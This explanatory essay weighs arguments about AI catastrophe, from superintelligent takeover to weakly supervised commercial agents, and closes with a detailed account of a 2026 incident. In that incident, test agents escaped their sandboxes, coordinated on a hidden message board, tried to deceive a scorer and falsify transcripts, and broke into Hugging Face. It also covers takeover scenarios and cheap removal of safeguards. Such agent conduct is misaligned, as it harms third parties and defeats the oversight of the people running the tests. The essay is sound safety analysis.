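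A misaligned superintelligence could endanger people without any malice. People need food, water and air, and it could use the same matter and energy for something else. They could also threaten it by building a second superintelligence with different goals. Even an AI that considered people harmless might kill them as a side effect. MIRI imagines self-replicating machinery spreading so fast that its waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable within months. Yudkowsky, whom Newport quotes in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, compares such an AI to builders who put up a skyscraper where an ant heap used to be, without trying to kill the ants.

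Grace objects that a reason to do something may be very weak. She would like some good romance in her life, and owning the universe would presumably help, but it would be "super duper duper expensive and hard", so she doesn't consider it. Nearly all human goals are like this. Takeover makes sense for an AI only if it is easy compared with the alternatives, and nobody has shown that it usually would be. The AI would also have to care about the distant future. Someone trying to win a timed chess game, for example, has no time to invest in getting better at chess. Peter Salib, a law professor, doubts that self-improvement, another supposedly universal subgoal, is universal. An AI might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor, the same alignment problem its developers have, and so might regard improvement as a risk.

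MIRI argues that the effort and risk of taking over the world would deter a superintelligence less than they deter Grace, because it would be much better placed to succeed. This may well be true, but it makes the premise about the AI's motives depend on the premise about its power. An attempted takeover would be a terrible gamble for an AI only slightly stronger than humanity. Avoiding shutdown is much easier than conquering a planet, so one would expect it sooner, in weaker systems pursuing more modest goals.

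### Could it win?

MIRI asks readers to picture a superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and who think 10,000 times as fast as people. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. They would beat us with better technology, as a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century. Their progress would not be 10,000 times as fast as ours, because experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. But they could plan like designers of space probes, who simulate nearly everything because real tests are slow and expensive. They might also prefer tiny machines or engineered microbes, which work faster than anything on a human scale. And they could prepare many attempts at once, only one of which would have to succeed.

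Critics of this premise say it confuses intelligence with power. Mueller's *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025) denies both that machines acquire autonomous aims and that superior calculation would give them control of physical resources. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that other people accumulated and from a society that lets him use it. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the great mathematician John von Neumann. If an AI is somewhat cleverer than a person, we should compare its likely achievements with a person's, not with a civilisation's.

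In other words, one superhuman AI would not be enough. But owners run many copies of a model at once, and Grace herself guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing human knowledge and at coordinating. Bales and colleagues list large numbers of AIs as a separate route to power, alongside extreme ability. Their third route is that people might hand power over, for example by letting AI control military drones. Grace had hoped that distrust would work against this: AI would not hold property or positions of authority, its earnings would go to its owners, and people would treat it with suspicion. That restraint depends on how owners behave, so her objection is much stronger if owners are cautious than if they compete to give agents more access.

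Grace also objects to the argument as a whole. Most of its premises still sound reasonable if "AI" is replaced with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals that are not quite the public's, they seek power, and they can do things that no individual can, yet they have not destroyed the world. One reply is that corporations consist of people, who depend on the same environment as everyone else and can refuse to cooperate. Grace accepts that this might be the difference, but thinks the argument for catastrophe should then include it. She concluded that the risk was a reasonable concern, but could not see how anyone would come to think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. That still seems about right for the five premises taken together, although the doubts about whether companies would build agents have largely gone.

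### Why a careful owner would fail too

Yudkowsky and Soares consider even the more cautious AI companies reckless. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that cutting corners is often good for business ("Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent?"). Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people after managers played down a flaw they knew about, yet both firms remained giants.

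All of that would also fit the owner-control picture. The two pictures differ because the same page further claims that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. MIRI likewise says that it makes no difference whether the builder is a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship. The builders of a powerful technology ordinarily control it, but MIRI says that with an artificial superintelligence (ASI), "the ASI has you," meaning that the builders would not be in control.

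A careful owner could test the system thoroughly, but a system that was waiting for a chance to take over would pass. The owner could keep the computer deep underground with no network connection, but then the system would do nothing useful. The owner could ask other AI systems to do the alignment work, if there were some reason to trust them. Or the owner could notice the danger and stop, but a less careful competitor would carry on. Developers also can't use the usual engineering method of failing, learning and trying again, because a weaker system that cannot take over the world gives little information about one that can. Bales and colleagues make the milder claim that well-meaning developers may lack the tools to avert catastrophe.

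Steven Pinker objects that people design these systems and can design them to be safe, and that companies have a commercial interest in doing so because catastrophes are bad for business. That gives owners a motive to be careful, but it doesn't provide the missing method for making the systems safe. A more promising objection is that the step from a safe system to an unstoppable one may not be sudden. Grace points out that a feedback loop can be slow, and that people might get decades of experience with AI systems that try to grab power and fail. If so, a competent owner could learn from those failures, and much of the difference between the two pictures would disappear. If the step is sudden, the owner will lack that experience when it is needed.

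Soares's claim that superhuman AI would kill everyone is conditional. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he tied it to present methods and to the present "lack of understanding" of AI. He has not said that no owner could ever control such an AI.

### Dangerous even if it obeys

*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that humanity would be in serious danger even if every superintelligence faithfully did what its owner asked. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, thinks the debate about whether AI will "go rogue" has distracted people from the power that superintelligence would give to whoever, or whatever, controls it.

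His main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence to design and help release a catastrophic virus. One such cult, Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, and by one historian's account police found that it had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. An aligned AI would refuse the request, but alignment means a different thing to each owner, and militaries and idealistic open-source groups will want systems that refuse less. Removing safeguards can also be cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it took only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents.

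Nielsen considers this a case of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, that there may be some cheap and easily made technology capable of ending civilisation. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". Whether these recipes exist depends on nature, not on AI, but a superintelligence could find in a few years what might have taken people centuries. The knowledge of biology that a scientific tool needs to cure diseases is also enough to cause them.

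Nielsen therefore reaches the unusual conclusion that some alignment research may be making things worse. Training the model on people's ratings made ChatGPT much more polite, which helped to make it hugely successful and to set off the race that worries him. Alignment makes AI easier to sell and so brings the dangerous capabilities closer. He thinks people mistake controlling a superintelligence for being safe from it, but he does not want unaligned AI instead.

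Nielsen's argument fits neither picture, because the catastrophe could happen while every owner was in full control of its AI. It also undermines a common reason for dismissing the subject. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) says he worries less about AI killing all of humanity than about "some humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". If Nielsen is right, people using AI against other people could itself kill all of humanity.

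Nielsen thinks the strongest objection to his argument is that societies have usually handled dangerous inventions as they arrived. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch the few people who want to cause mass death, and use superintelligent AI for defence as well. He expects this to work for a while, but he doubts that societies can keep up if dangerous inventions arrive too quickly, or if attack is easier than defence, as it is with nuclear weapons. Aligned superintelligences might also decline to develop anything that existing institutions could not manage, but only if all their owners wanted them to. The danger depends largely on whether a recipe for ruin exists, and Nielsen acknowledges that nobody knows of one so far.

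## Why might privately owned AI be the likelier danger?

Nobody has built a superintelligence, and perhaps no recipe for ruin exists. The case for worrying more about owners begins with things that do exist: capable agents, and companies that don't watch them closely. It has five steps:

1. AI well short of superintelligence can already do serious harm.
2. Companies and their customers run it in huge numbers, with little human attention.
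3. Competition, secrecy and cost keep their control over it weak.
4. Failures can spread, or happen in many places at once, before anyone stops them.
5. So this route to catastrophe is likelier than one that needs a superintelligence.

The first four steps are claims about AI and the companies that run it, and evidence can support or weaken them. Step 5 is a comparison, and it needs more support than the first four provide. Most of the writers whose work this argument draws on accept two or three of the steps, and several would reject the conclusion.

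### Harm without superintelligence

Step 1 has support from people who otherwise disagree about most things. Kapoor and Narayanan don't think a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, but they still call cyberattacks an urgent risk because agents can carry them out on their own. An agent that designed a pathogen would still need somebody to grow it. Kapoor and Narayanan think it plausible, but not certain, that better agents will upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

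In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework, in one of its models. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, Bilge (2026), of the campaign group ControlAI, took this as a warning about superintelligence, but a model could receive that rating without being superintelligent. A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, as Franzen reported.

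Both statements come from companies that sell AI. Klonick borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for warnings that also serve as advertising, since only an impressive product could be that dangerous. This is a reason to discount Amodei's forecast somewhat, but much less of a reason to discount Kapoor and Narayanan, who have no model to sell.

Step 1 is therefore fairly well supported, as long as "serious" means something like a costly cyberattack. The 2026 break-ins fell far short of the threshold for bounded loss of control.

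### Many agents and few people watching

Personal agents became a mass product within a few months of 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the company's agent, in a month and a half, according to the broadcaster CNA. In December OpenAI opened its own personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune reported that Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects, without waiting for a request. Having an account doesn't mean running an agent all night, and most of these agents presumably run small errands. But the customers are ordinary people who have no security team and no particular reason to check their agents' logs.

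Somebody's personal agent has already harmed a stranger. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular free program for drawing charts, turned down code that an agent had submitted. The agent looked into his past contributions and published a blog post attacking him by name as a prejudiced gatekeeper. Shambaugh described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and described leaving it mostly unsupervised. The harm was small, and the owner could have stopped the agent at any time but wasn't watching it. Shambaugh had no way to find out whom to complain to.

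Developers are deliberately moving in the same direction. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand as much of their research as possible to AI over about two years. People would read the results of experiments that AI had run and review reports that AI had written, so overseers would learn about the agents mainly from the agents themselves.

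Software companies may do something similar with the job of keeping their systems running. Engineers traditionally take turns being "on call" to answer alarms, even at night. Boris Tane argues that AI agents should answer the alarms instead and wake a person only when they are stuck. He has started a company based on this idea, though he expects most teams to refuse. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, replies that AI agents are the most complex software people have ever built, so a company that puts them in charge of a complicated system is adding something even more complicated to it.

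The danger of paying little attention to a system depends on what it can do and how it fails. Nobody watches each lift in an office block, because a lift can do few things and stops when it fails. An agent with an email account and a credit card can do many things and may not stop when it fails. Step 2 is an accurate description, but its importance depends on what owners allow their agents to do.

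### Why control might stay weak

Companies have reputations to protect, which is an obvious objection to step 3. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a security specialist asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Hugging Face was forgiving. Klonick reports that its chief executive thanked OpenAI's team and called it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously". OpenAI then enrolled Hugging Face in a programme that gave it the same models' defensive abilities. Klonick adds that nobody outside the company had overseen the test and that it was unclear who was liable for the harm. Liability matters because an owner keeps all the money it saves by supervising its agents lightly, while much of the damage falls on other people.

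Even a company that sincerely wants to be careful can become careless. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply an idea that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the *Challenger* disaster. *Normalisation of deviance* is the process by which people break a safety rule, see nothing bad happen, and come to regard the breach as normal. The managers who approved the launch believed, after years of successful flights, that the shuttle would fly safely. They did not knowingly risk seven lives to meet a deadline. Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind this process and argue that all four operate at AI companies.

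| Mechanism | In an earlier disaster | In AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | After repeated delays, engineers who wanted to postpone *Challenger*'s launch had to prove that it was unsafe | Staff who want to hold back a model must win the argument against staff who want to release it |
| False assurance from past success | Earlier shuttles survived erosion of their seals, so managers came to accept the erosion | A model passes its tests and causes no incident, so its developer trusts the same tests for a stronger one |
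| Structural secrecy | Operators at Three Mile Island handled small faults informally, and the people who could have acted on the pattern never saw it | Safety researchers' findings may not reach the people who decide on a release |
| Weaker outside oversight | Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX that the regulator nominally oversaw | Developers define, run and enforce their own safety tests |

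The parallels are good, but they don't prove much about AI companies. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that we can learn from such cases how drift works, but not how often it ends in failure. Many organisations under the same pressures may never have had a disaster. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, but researchers who set out to apply the idea were likely to find it.

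Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that when safety researchers resign or a developer rewrites its safety policy, the company may be either drifting or learning. They suggest looking at when the policy changes. Revisions that follow new safety information would point to learning, while loosening that follows a competitor's release would point to drift. Developers have published enough revisions to check this, but nobody has yet done so. Barkett and colleagues also concede that AI companies know far more about their own dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. They doubt that this awareness is enough if the organisation stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

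The evidence on secrecy is mixed too. OpenAI published a technical account of the July break-in, and two independent research firms released their own reports on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Few industries would have been so open within six weeks. But according to Obsolete, a newsletter that campaigns against the industry, OpenAI did not let the outside investigators examine a later event in which agents took control of a whole cluster of its research servers. And shortly after OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, the Financial Times reported that the company had dismantled the team responsible for assessing such capabilities, as Bilge noted. OpenAI could have moved that work elsewhere, so the report does not establish that the assessments stopped.

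Perhaps the strongest evidence for step 3 is that two sceptics, Narayanan and Kapoor, have moved towards it. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that people could stay in control of AI without drastic new policies. By September 2026, they were calling for new research on control, tools that make known techniques usable, and standards to ensure that companies adopt them. They remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep up if companies invest in it, which is a much more conditional position than the one they took in 2025.

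### How small failures become large ones

Step 4 needs an explanation of how an ordinary lapse could become a catastrophe. Perrow's theory of normal accidents offers one based on two properties of a system. In a *complex* system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot easily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, each event sets off the next so quickly that there is little time or slack for anyone to step in. Where both are present, Perrow expected some serious accidents however good the management was, because unplanned interactions are likely and hard to stop once they begin. Extra safeguards may not help, since each is another part that can interact with the rest, and people who know there is a backup sometimes take less care.

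Agents seem to make systems both more complex and more tightly coupled. They find routes through a computer system that its designers never considered, and they work much faster than the people responsible for them. But those labels are easy to apply, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reasonably argues that anyone who applies Perrow to an AI deployment should describe the actual interactions. For a power grid, that means specifying which agents can reach which controls, what each would do when another misbehaved, and how long the engineers would have. Without those details, Perrow's theory gives a reason to look for trouble but is not enough to forecast it. Some organisations have also run hazardous technology for decades with very few accidents. Air traffic control is the usual example.

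In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Cook explains why disasters are rare in hospitals and power plants even though these systems always contain flaws. They have layers of defence, so a catastrophe requires several small failures, each harmless alone, to combine. Most sequences that could end badly stop early, and those that get further usually stop because a worker notices. This is mildly reassuring about any single failure by an AI agent, but less so if the company has replaced the workers who used to notice.

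Systems at many companies can also fail at once without one failure causing another. Thousands of businesses may rent the same model, so a fault in it could affect all of them at the same time, much as one faulty security update disrupted airlines around the world in 2024. Gyges argues that the worst result of that episode was a cancelled flight, because booking systems do not fly planes. One supplier's error can reach a huge number of companies within hours, but the harm depends on what those companies have connected to the faulty system.

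### Missing feedback and wrong beliefs

Perrow's theory applies to whole systems and gives a manager little to act on. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson proposed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which is meant to help engineers learn from accidents instead of just assigning blame. STAMP treats safety as a matter of control. A *controller*, which can be a person or a thing, has to keep a process within safe limits. An accident happens when this control is inadequate, which can happen even if every part works as designed.

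Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapted the model to systems that contain AI. They describe a loop with four parts. A human controller sends commands through an *actuator*, such as a button that revokes an agent's access. The commands affect the *controlled process*, which includes the AI. Information comes back through a *sensor*, such as a log or an alarm. The controller decides what to do next using a *process model*, the controller's beliefs about what the process is doing and how it will respond.

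Suppose that the wholesaler whose agent deleted a supplier's records liked the savings and now has 300 agents working in its suppliers' systems every night. One manager is responsible for them and is asleep. The hazard analysis that goes with STAMP, called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), would take the wholesaler through four stages:

1. Name the losses to prevent, and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss here is a supplier's records. The hazard is that agents can delete records while nobody is in a position to intervene.
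2. Draw the control structure: who can command the agents, by what means, and what they get to see.
3. List the ways in which each command could be unsafe. The manager might never revoke access, or might revoke it needlessly, halfway through a transfer that leaves both copies of a file useless. He might act six hours late. He might restore access too soon.
4. Ask why he would do any of these things.

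At the fourth stage, his feedback is poor and his beliefs are out of date. The feedback is poor because he relies on a summary the agents write each morning, and an agent that does not regard a deletion as a mistake will not report it. He thinks the agents cannot delete anything, which was true until a supplier changed its permissions in the spring. He also assumes the new version of the model can do only what the old one did, so his safeguards suit a weaker system. Barrett and colleagues also include the reverse error, in which a controller overestimates an AI and relies on it for work it cannot do.

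Other causes lie in the business around him. The agents act faster than he can respond, so he would have to predict trouble instead of reacting to it. The wholesaler no longer has staff who can place orders by hand, so switching off the agents would halt trade, and he hesitates when he should act. The company also used to pay someone to check the logs at two in the morning, but stopped after eight months without trouble. Barrett and colleagues warn against this mistake of taking an absence of accidents as proof that a precaution was unnecessary.

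None of the agents in this story has a hidden purpose, but the analysis also covers agents that do. If an AI behaved well in testing while concealing its real aims, its controller would again hold a false belief and trust feedback it should not have trusted. A working sensor does not guarantee control either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June 2026, weeks before anyone outside knew of the break-in at Hugging Face, and that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop.

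STPA is better suited to finding weaknesses than to estimating risk. The wholesaler can use it to see that its manager's beliefs may be wrong, but not how often this will matter. Barrett and colleagues also studied only a simple loop, with human controllers on one side and a system containing AI on the other. They left out interactions between agents and between different companies' systems, and step 4 depends most on these. They consider it an open question whether the method could apply to a superintelligence. They observe that a chief executive manages to control an organisation of thousands that is collectively much more capable than any one person, but deception by an AI could be faster and more widespread than deception by staff.

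### Would it be enough to pay attention?

Gyges's essay *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, from November 2026, accepts much of this diagnosis but reaches an optimistic conclusion. It argues that there is no rogue AI, only AI that "someone forgot to turn off" or was not paying attention to. On this account, the agents that broke into real companies had orders to hack and chose the wrong targets. Gyges's solution is to make people watch what they are doing, as happens with airlines, pharmacists, banks and power plants. Gyges thinks companies mostly do this already because, after one big incident in July, none of them wants to get into trouble for the next.

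Gyges also argues that computers are becoming harder to break into. An AI that can find a flaw can help fix it, and nobody can exploit a flaw after it is fixed. Far more people and money go into repairing flaws than into exploiting them. And most essential equipment, such as power substations, is not on the internet.

If this is right, step 3 describes a phase that is nearly over. The comparison with airlines is a good one because flying is safe, but airlines and power plants have inspectors, licences and laws, many of which followed fatal accidents. By Gyges's own account, the AI companies are supervising themselves without legal compulsion. According to the theory of normalised deviance, people also overrate evidence such as four months without a big public incident. The companies may be watching carefully now and less carefully in two years, when new employees will know about the events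 of July 2026 only secondhand.

The point about essential equipment is stronger. It makes one popular scenario, in which an escaped agent hacks its way across the power grid, considerably harder to believe. It is a weaker objection to the owner-control picture, which is mainly about access that owners grant. If a bank lets agents approve payments, for example, fixing security flaws would not remove that access.

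Gyges also expects smarter AI to be better at working out what people really want. Archer and Suhendra disagree. They call language models "plot extenders" that carry a plan forward from whatever came before but cannot recognise when it has become absurd and stop to question it. Archer and Suhendra seem too confident about what such models can never do. Still, if they are even partly right, more capable agents will need supervision for longer than Gyges assumes.

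### From more failures to a likelier catastrophe

None of these writers defends step 5 outright. Barkett and colleagues come closest, because they think AI companies tend towards failure however capable the AI becomes, but they don't compare this danger with a misaligned superintelligence. Piper and Bilge would accept most of steps 1 to 3, but they are alarmed by what the companies are heading towards, which Piper calls a "machine god". Klonick and Gyges blame the companies and don't predict a catastrophe.

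Step 5 is attractive because it seems to assume so little. It needs neither a superintelligence nor an AI with secret goals, and a catastrophe with fewer requirements ought to be likelier. But steps 1 to 4 mostly support a claim about failures, and more frequent failures don't necessarily make a catastrophe likelier. Bicycles, for example, have more accidents than airliners but are less likely to kill 200 people at once.

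Frequent failures may help prevent a catastrophe. Kapoor and Narayanan note that rogue behaviour by agents came to light while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and that the public reacted fiercely. If small failures reliably come before large ones, and owners respond to them, then the danger in the owner-control picture comes with plenty of warning. Barkett and colleagues are less hopeful because, although investigators could work out what had gone wrong with *Challenger* and NASA could reform, a big enough AI failure might leave nobody able to understand it or recover from it.

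So the argument needs a sixth claim, that the damage from failures will grow faster than owners learn to prevent them. That could well be true, given how quickly agents are improving and how many people are acquiring them. But the claim compares how fast two things will change, and steps 1 to 4 describe only where they start.

### What does private ownership add?

Very little of the mechanism depends on the owner being a company. A government agency launched *Challenger*, and the Soviet state ran Chernobyl. Barrett and colleagues illustrate their method with an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats for bomb threats. Governments also compete with one another, and they can keep secrets that a company cannot. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they do not distinguish companies from states, and they leave open whether safety commitments erode differently in the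 two.

Private ownership adds commercial pressure. Amodei has written in an essay that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year and that so much money makes any restraint very hard to impose, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic's CEO just warned everyone*. (He also called AI companies "the next tier of risk" in the essay, but he meant their power over their users, not the chance that they lose control of AI, so the remark doesn't show that he supports the owner-control picture.) Private ownership also means many more owners. A state programme might have a handful of trained operators, while a consumer product has millions, any of whom can make a mistake.

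On the other hand, a government can intervene when a company's AI becomes dangerous. Klonick recounts that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use, and that OpenAI delayed a release at the government's request. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026), estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, supposing that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably obeys whoever runs it. Routes involving only the leader of an AI company account for about 8 of those percentage points. That share is low mainly because a company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. These numbers are largely guesswork, and they concern deliberate seizures of power with obedient AI, but the same reasoning applies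 when a company cannot stop its agents. A government can cut the power or seize the servers, provided that it finds out in time, while an army that loses control of its own AI has no higher authority to turn to.

Private ownership therefore probably makes failures more common but the worst ones somewhat easier to stop. State-run AI still deserves attention, even though most leading developers are companies, because states may be the more dangerous owners.

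Open-weight AI is a harder case. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The developer has given up control deliberately, so it is odd to say that it lost control. Each person who runs a copy may control that copy perfectly well, but the developer can no longer recall the model. A company that discovers a dangerous fault in a model on its own servers can quickly correct it for every customer, but it cannot make people delete copies they have downloaded. Barrett and colleagues list systems with no single controller among the cases their framework does not yet cover.

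Open models also have a defensive use. When OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face, the company could not defend itself with the best American models, because the US government had made their developers limit what the models could do in cybersecurity. It had to use Chinese models instead, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Frustrated by this, Nvidia and more than 40 other organisations formed an alliance to develop open security tools, although Platformer considered it mostly a lobbying effort.

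The owner-control picture is weakest for open models, because it assumes that someone can be held responsible. A court could fine the operator of a copy that did harm, and the police could seize the computer it ran on. Neither would affect the other copies, and the developer could not switch those off.

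## What happened when companies' AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but only if the developer notices that something is wrong. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI took about a week to learn what its agents had done to Hugging Face, and Anthropic discovered one of its agents' break-ins about seven months after it happened. The OpenAI case is by far the best documented.

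### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task requires an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without many of the safeguards it applies to its public products. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

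Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a virtual computer with no connection to the internet or other agents. But agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI gave them all access to one internal service that supplied it. The agents found ways to use that service to reach one another, and then the internet.

ExploitGym's designers unintentionally included some impossible tasks, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is serious enough to let an attacker in. They estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into by the specified route. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed with one another during the attack. Many of the agents also had enough computing budget to run for days, and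 they rarely gave up.

### The warning signs

The trouble had begun two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent working on a spreadsheet task on 8 May needed online files but had no internet access. It tried to get out of its sandbox and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note on the shared software service, asking whether other agents had a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team saw an agent using both the notes and the internet.

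On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the software service. An alert followed the next day. Staff had worked out that agents were using the service as a message board, but they let the test continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the service and it stopped working. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. The leaders of this response did not know about the message board, although other staff had seen it in May and again in June. Testing resumed on 7 July.

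### The attack, 8 to 13 July

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents. Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a new way to leave messages and asked for help. Other agents came across the request while looking for ways to cheat. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one reasoned. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

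Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and they could have submitted it. But some had read the academic paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, the records of what they had done, and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. The agents spent the next few days trying to deceive the scorer, although OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check.

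On 9 July an agent with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the message board. It began assigning work to other agents, which often passed parts of it on. Some tried to swap the programs they were supposed to attack for easier ones, and others tried to falsify their transcripts or tamper with the grading. The same day, agents took over a workspace that somebody had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as an outside base.

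Some of the agents thought Hugging Face might hold records showing how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. Early on 11 July agents extracted private data from a Hugging Face server, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands on the company's machines. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined in, and about 700 agents took part in all.

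Then, at about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that seemed to be the main coordinators. Investigators still don't know why. They suspect that some outside process shut the agents down. This was presumably not a response to the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know about it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### How OpenAI found out

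Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the company said it suspected an AI agent acting on its own, but it did not yet know whose. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

Meanwhile OpenAI's agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a cluster of research computers, and unusual activity set off an alert the same day. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online. When the investigators asked Hugging Face about the credentials, they learned that the company had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

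By then OpenAI had begun disabling ExploitGym throughout the company. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down everything running on that family of research models, but they later found another little-used version and shut it down on 29 July. The company also locked away the main model and paused part of the training of its newest models.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data, and copied private test material to public pages. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. They proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, but nobody accepted it. Modal's technology chief told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Modal's own platform "was not compromised in any way", and that its customer had left the workspace open to anyone on the internet. OpenAI found no effect on its own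 customers' data.

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had such monitors in July but was not running them on these tests. Its claim is plausible, but OpenAI refined its monitoring after studying this incident, so the claim does not show how well the system would handle an unfamiliar one.

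### What the outside investigators found

The independent report released with OpenAI's own on 26 August was *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The agents could already produce the answers to the test, so early accounts that described the attack as an attempt to steal them were not quite right. METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer, while 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Most had several motives. The scorer seemed to be the main one for about 60 agents, and solutions or earlier records for about 30. An AI sorted the agents by motive, and the investigators did not have time to check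 its work carefully. OpenAI put more weight on the search for solutions, which it called a primary driver of the incident.

Some agents had only a vague idea of what they would gain. The first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers was trying to find other agents' logs that might contain something new. It reasoned that it had a large budget and could "help broader ecosystem".

The agents' cooperation is probably the strangest part of the story. They set up mailboxes and used words such as HOLD and VETO to keep out of one another's way. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. In one case, a coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", because a failed experiment would leave it with no way to recover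 its task. The volunteer, which already thought it had no chance of passing, agreed.

The agents did not always cooperate well. One announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and took the silence as permission. Agents also overwrote one another's work and complained about it. Still, METR found that the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. An OpenAI researcher suggested that they cooperated because they had been trained to work together on some tasks, but METR did not investigate this.

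The agents often knew they were out of bounds. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". METR checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for this awareness and saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. These doubts very rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the stolen credentials. When an agent suggested emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, another objected that this would be social engineering, which means tricking a person into helping.

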